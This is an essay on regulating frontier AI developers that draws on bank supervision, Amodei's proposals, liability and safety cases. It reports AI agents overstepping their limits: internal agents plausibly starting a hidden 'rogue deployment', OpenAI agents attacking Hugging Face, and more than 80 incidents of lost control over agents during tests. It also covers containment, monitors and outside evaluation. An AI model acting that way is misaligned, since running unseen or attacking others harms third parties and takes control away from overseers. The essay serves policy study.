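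Rules on how AI companies use their own models internally address a danger that outsiders have only recently begun to document. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing models to the bill after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public can't see containment, just as it can't see new water pipes, and in both cases a public failure gave politicians a reason to care.

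Employees of AI companies know things that no register would contain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. They may be wrong, but a regulator would want to hear their reasons. There is little evidence yet on whether legal protection makes AI employees more willing to share them.

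Most of these measures are too new in AI for anyone to have tested them. The closest thing to a test comes from banking, where governments have supervised banks continuously and confidentially for decades.

### Closer supervision of banks

Bank regulation sets rules, such as a minimum capital ratio. Bank supervisors read a bank's internal documents, question its managers and tell them what to change. Much of this happens in private, so its effects are hard for outsiders to measure (Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016).

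Comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would be misleading, because supervisors deliberately spend more time on troubled banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks that rank differently by size within their Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in each of the 12 districts get the most attention from supervisors. For example, one bank with $20 billion in assets might be the third largest in its district, while a similar bank is the fifteenth largest in a district full of big banks. The first will get more of its supervisors' time for reasons that have little to do with its own risk.

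Records of how supervisors spent their hours confirmed this pattern, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. The researchers also matched top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere. The top-ranked banks made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They grew as fast and were as profitable as the others, so the extra safety seems to have cost them little.

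This is good evidence that hidden supervision can work, but the researchers could not assign supervisors at random, so other differences between banks might explain the result. The biggest bank in a region may also have more cautious managers, or a local newspaper that watches it closely. The study also measured ordinary ups and downs rather than rare failures. A supervisor who steadies a bank in a normal recession might still miss the rare weakness that destroys it, and rare disasters matter most in AI.

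Supervisors can also shift their effort to where the problems are. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) found that the Federal Reserve spent more hours on larger, riskier and more complex banks, and reallocated hours in times of stress. Gujarat's pollution board used its discretion in much the same way. The Fed's hours also rose less than proportionally with a bank's size, so supervising one large bank took fewer hours than supervising several smaller banks with the same total assets. That is encouraging for AI, where a few large companies train the most capable models.

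### What supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank

The strongest evidence on the other side is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its own work found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, who led the review, said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as Zahn (2023) reported in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*.

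The review partly blamed a change of attitude. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the blog bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". Even with all its own records, the Federal Reserve struggled to say exactly how its supervisors had become less assertive.

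Outsiders could not have noticed at the time, because supervision could soften without a vote or an announcement. The findings were also confidential, so depositors did not know that 31 of them were open. By contrast, Congress had to vote to raise the asset threshold in 2018, and anybody could read the new number. The best argument for countable rules is that the public can see when a capital requirement is weak, whereas discretion can fail for years before outsiders learn of it. The review also concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, though they might not have saved it, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

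Supervision can reduce risk on average, as Hirtle and colleagues found, and still fail at one bank, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. That failure suggests that a regulator needs something to force a decision after its staff find a problem. An AI regulator could restrict a model automatically if the company had not fixed a serious flaw within 60 days, unless a named official signed a written reason for waiting. This would add a countable rule to confidential work that still relied on supervisors' judgement. Supervisors who disliked confrontation might respond by recording fewer serious flaws, so someone would still have to check for flaws they left out.

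### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI has no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's supervisors, but METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 came fairly close. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI speeds up a company's research, the company could develop dangerous models before it has safeguards for them.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024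 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

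METR's access still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two, which the company's public documents had obscured. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

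The factor of two mattered because Anthropic used it as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. An official who only counted published risk reports would have recorded Anthropic's and missed this possibility.

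Yet the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the removed material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

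That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger METR was studying. A company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. People who distrust work they cannot see would still have to take METR's word for the evidence it could not discuss.

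The assessment also took surprisingly little work. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 weeks of one person's time. A regulator that studied four such questions a year at each of six companies would need about 660 weeks of work, or 14 full-time specialists. Even five times that number would be a small agency. Recruiting the specialists, and getting them access to companies that had not invited them, would be much harder than paying for them.

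### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

METR had access to Anthropic because the company invited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to give outside evaluators the same access at every frontier developer. His September essay explained why a company's own reports are insufficient. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

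Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines five elements of a federal law:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the company.
3. Evaluators would work inside laboratories with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from taking over the development of its own successors. A company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.
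5. Government and industry would control the pace at which the most advanced models improve.

He also suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, VandeHei and Allen report.

The list mixes measures of both kinds. Anyone could count 90 days, though officials would first have to decide what it means for a model to "help" with research when engineers use one for almost everything. The evaluators would produce no useful count. A power to block training is visible to voters but depends on discretion, and Silicon Valley Bank shows how discretion can go wrong. If officials stopped a training run, the company would complain at once, but if they allowed a dangerous one, it might cause no visible harm for months. Officials would therefore have a reason to hesitate to stop a run even when they saw a problem.

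David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but start-ups cannot. If evaluators, tests and reports cost $30 million a year, that is 0.3% of revenue for a company taking in $10 billion but 30% for one taking in $100 million. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits on the same day.

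A law could avoid the fixed-cost problem by covering only the largest developers. But small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and alter them, so exempting their developers would leave some of the risk unregulated. The speed limit might also help the leaders, because if every company has to wait 90 days, one that is three months ahead stays three months ahead.

Other parts of the plan seem less self-serving. Amodei says explicitly that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits, a protection that a company writing a law for its own benefit would want (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, probably to its own disadvantage. Amodei may well be sincere and still propose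 rules that suit Anthropic, because he knows his own company best. Congress can judge the proposals for evaluators and a speed limit on their merits, and ask somebody else to write the exemptions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Unlike all of these measures, liability doesn't require officials to know which precautions a company takes. Suppose spending $10 million on better containment would cut a company's yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. If the company has to pay for accidents, the containment saves it $20 million a year on average, so it will buy the containment even if no inspector knows about it.

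California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This is close to the economic case for liability. (Bonta holds elected office, and the title suggests that a measure can be hard to count and still be good for publicity.)

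The suit claims under state law both that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive and its practices unfair, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category for interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

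Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. No court has ruled on this. If it is true, a subpoena uncovered about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure did, and far more than California's reporting law, which did not require OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

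Bonta is also seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. Although these penalties respond to harm, their total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

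The suit is only partly about harm that has already happened. The attackers reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and compensation for that alone would hardly change OpenAI's behaviour. The claims of deception and nuisance let the state act on the danger the attack revealed. If Bonta wins the orders he wants, the judge would also have to supervise OpenAI's compliance with them.

Liability gives companies far too little incentive to prevent the worst harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a precaution would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the precaution saves it at most $500 million, and it would refuse to pay $1 billion for it. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

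Legislators could narrow this gap by requiring insurance or by allowing larger damages after near misses. A draft House bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That would help most when the victims can be identified and the company is solvent. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it cannot ensure safety by itself.

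### Ways to check work that stays confidential

Supervisors and evaluators who work in secret can become lazy, friendly with the company or afraid of it. A government can guard against this without ranking them by how many visits they make, and three designs look promising.

Random inspection has the best evidence, because random re-checks were part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. An AI regulator could re-check its own staff's work in the same way. Suppose its staff found 50 serious flaws at AI companies in a year and failed to follow up on five. A second team that reopened ten cases at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. Similar checks of the files on Silicon Valley Bank might have revealed sooner what its supervisors had left unfinished. However, the second team in Gujarat could compare pollution readings, whereas two honest experts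 can disagree about whether an AI company has fixed its monitoring.

Published summaries of confidential reviews have a shorter record. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then published an assessment that also covered the company's redactions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic allowed this serious criticism to be published, though it could remove text from the review. But these cases come from one evaluator and a company that volunteered, and they don't show what Anthropic would have done without the reviews. METR has also acknowledged that a developer who tried could have gamed the practices in its 2025 pilot. A law could strengthen such reviews by making companies release the redacted evidence after, say,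 two years, when it would be of little use to rivals.

The third design is a structured safety argument, which engineers call a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as "no agent can leave our network undetected", and divides it into smaller ones. The smaller claims might be that the system logs every agent, that the monitor catches 99% of test escapes and that somebody responds to each alarm within ten minutes. The developer then gives evidence for each. An expert at the regulator has to accept the whole argument before the company can go ahead, so a missing piece can hold the company up, unlike a missing section of a filing.

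METR's review in May shows what such an expert can catch. Part of Anthropic's argument about automated research relied on a survey on the use of its models, which would have satisfied a clerk checking only that the report contained one. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and concluded that the cited results were little evidence of the overall risk.

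Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Offshore work became safer afterwards, but equipment and management changed too, so it is hard to say how much the safety cases contributed. Safety cases can also fail completely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and an independent adviser had reviewed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and understated the danger of having fuel near a hot pipe. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years.
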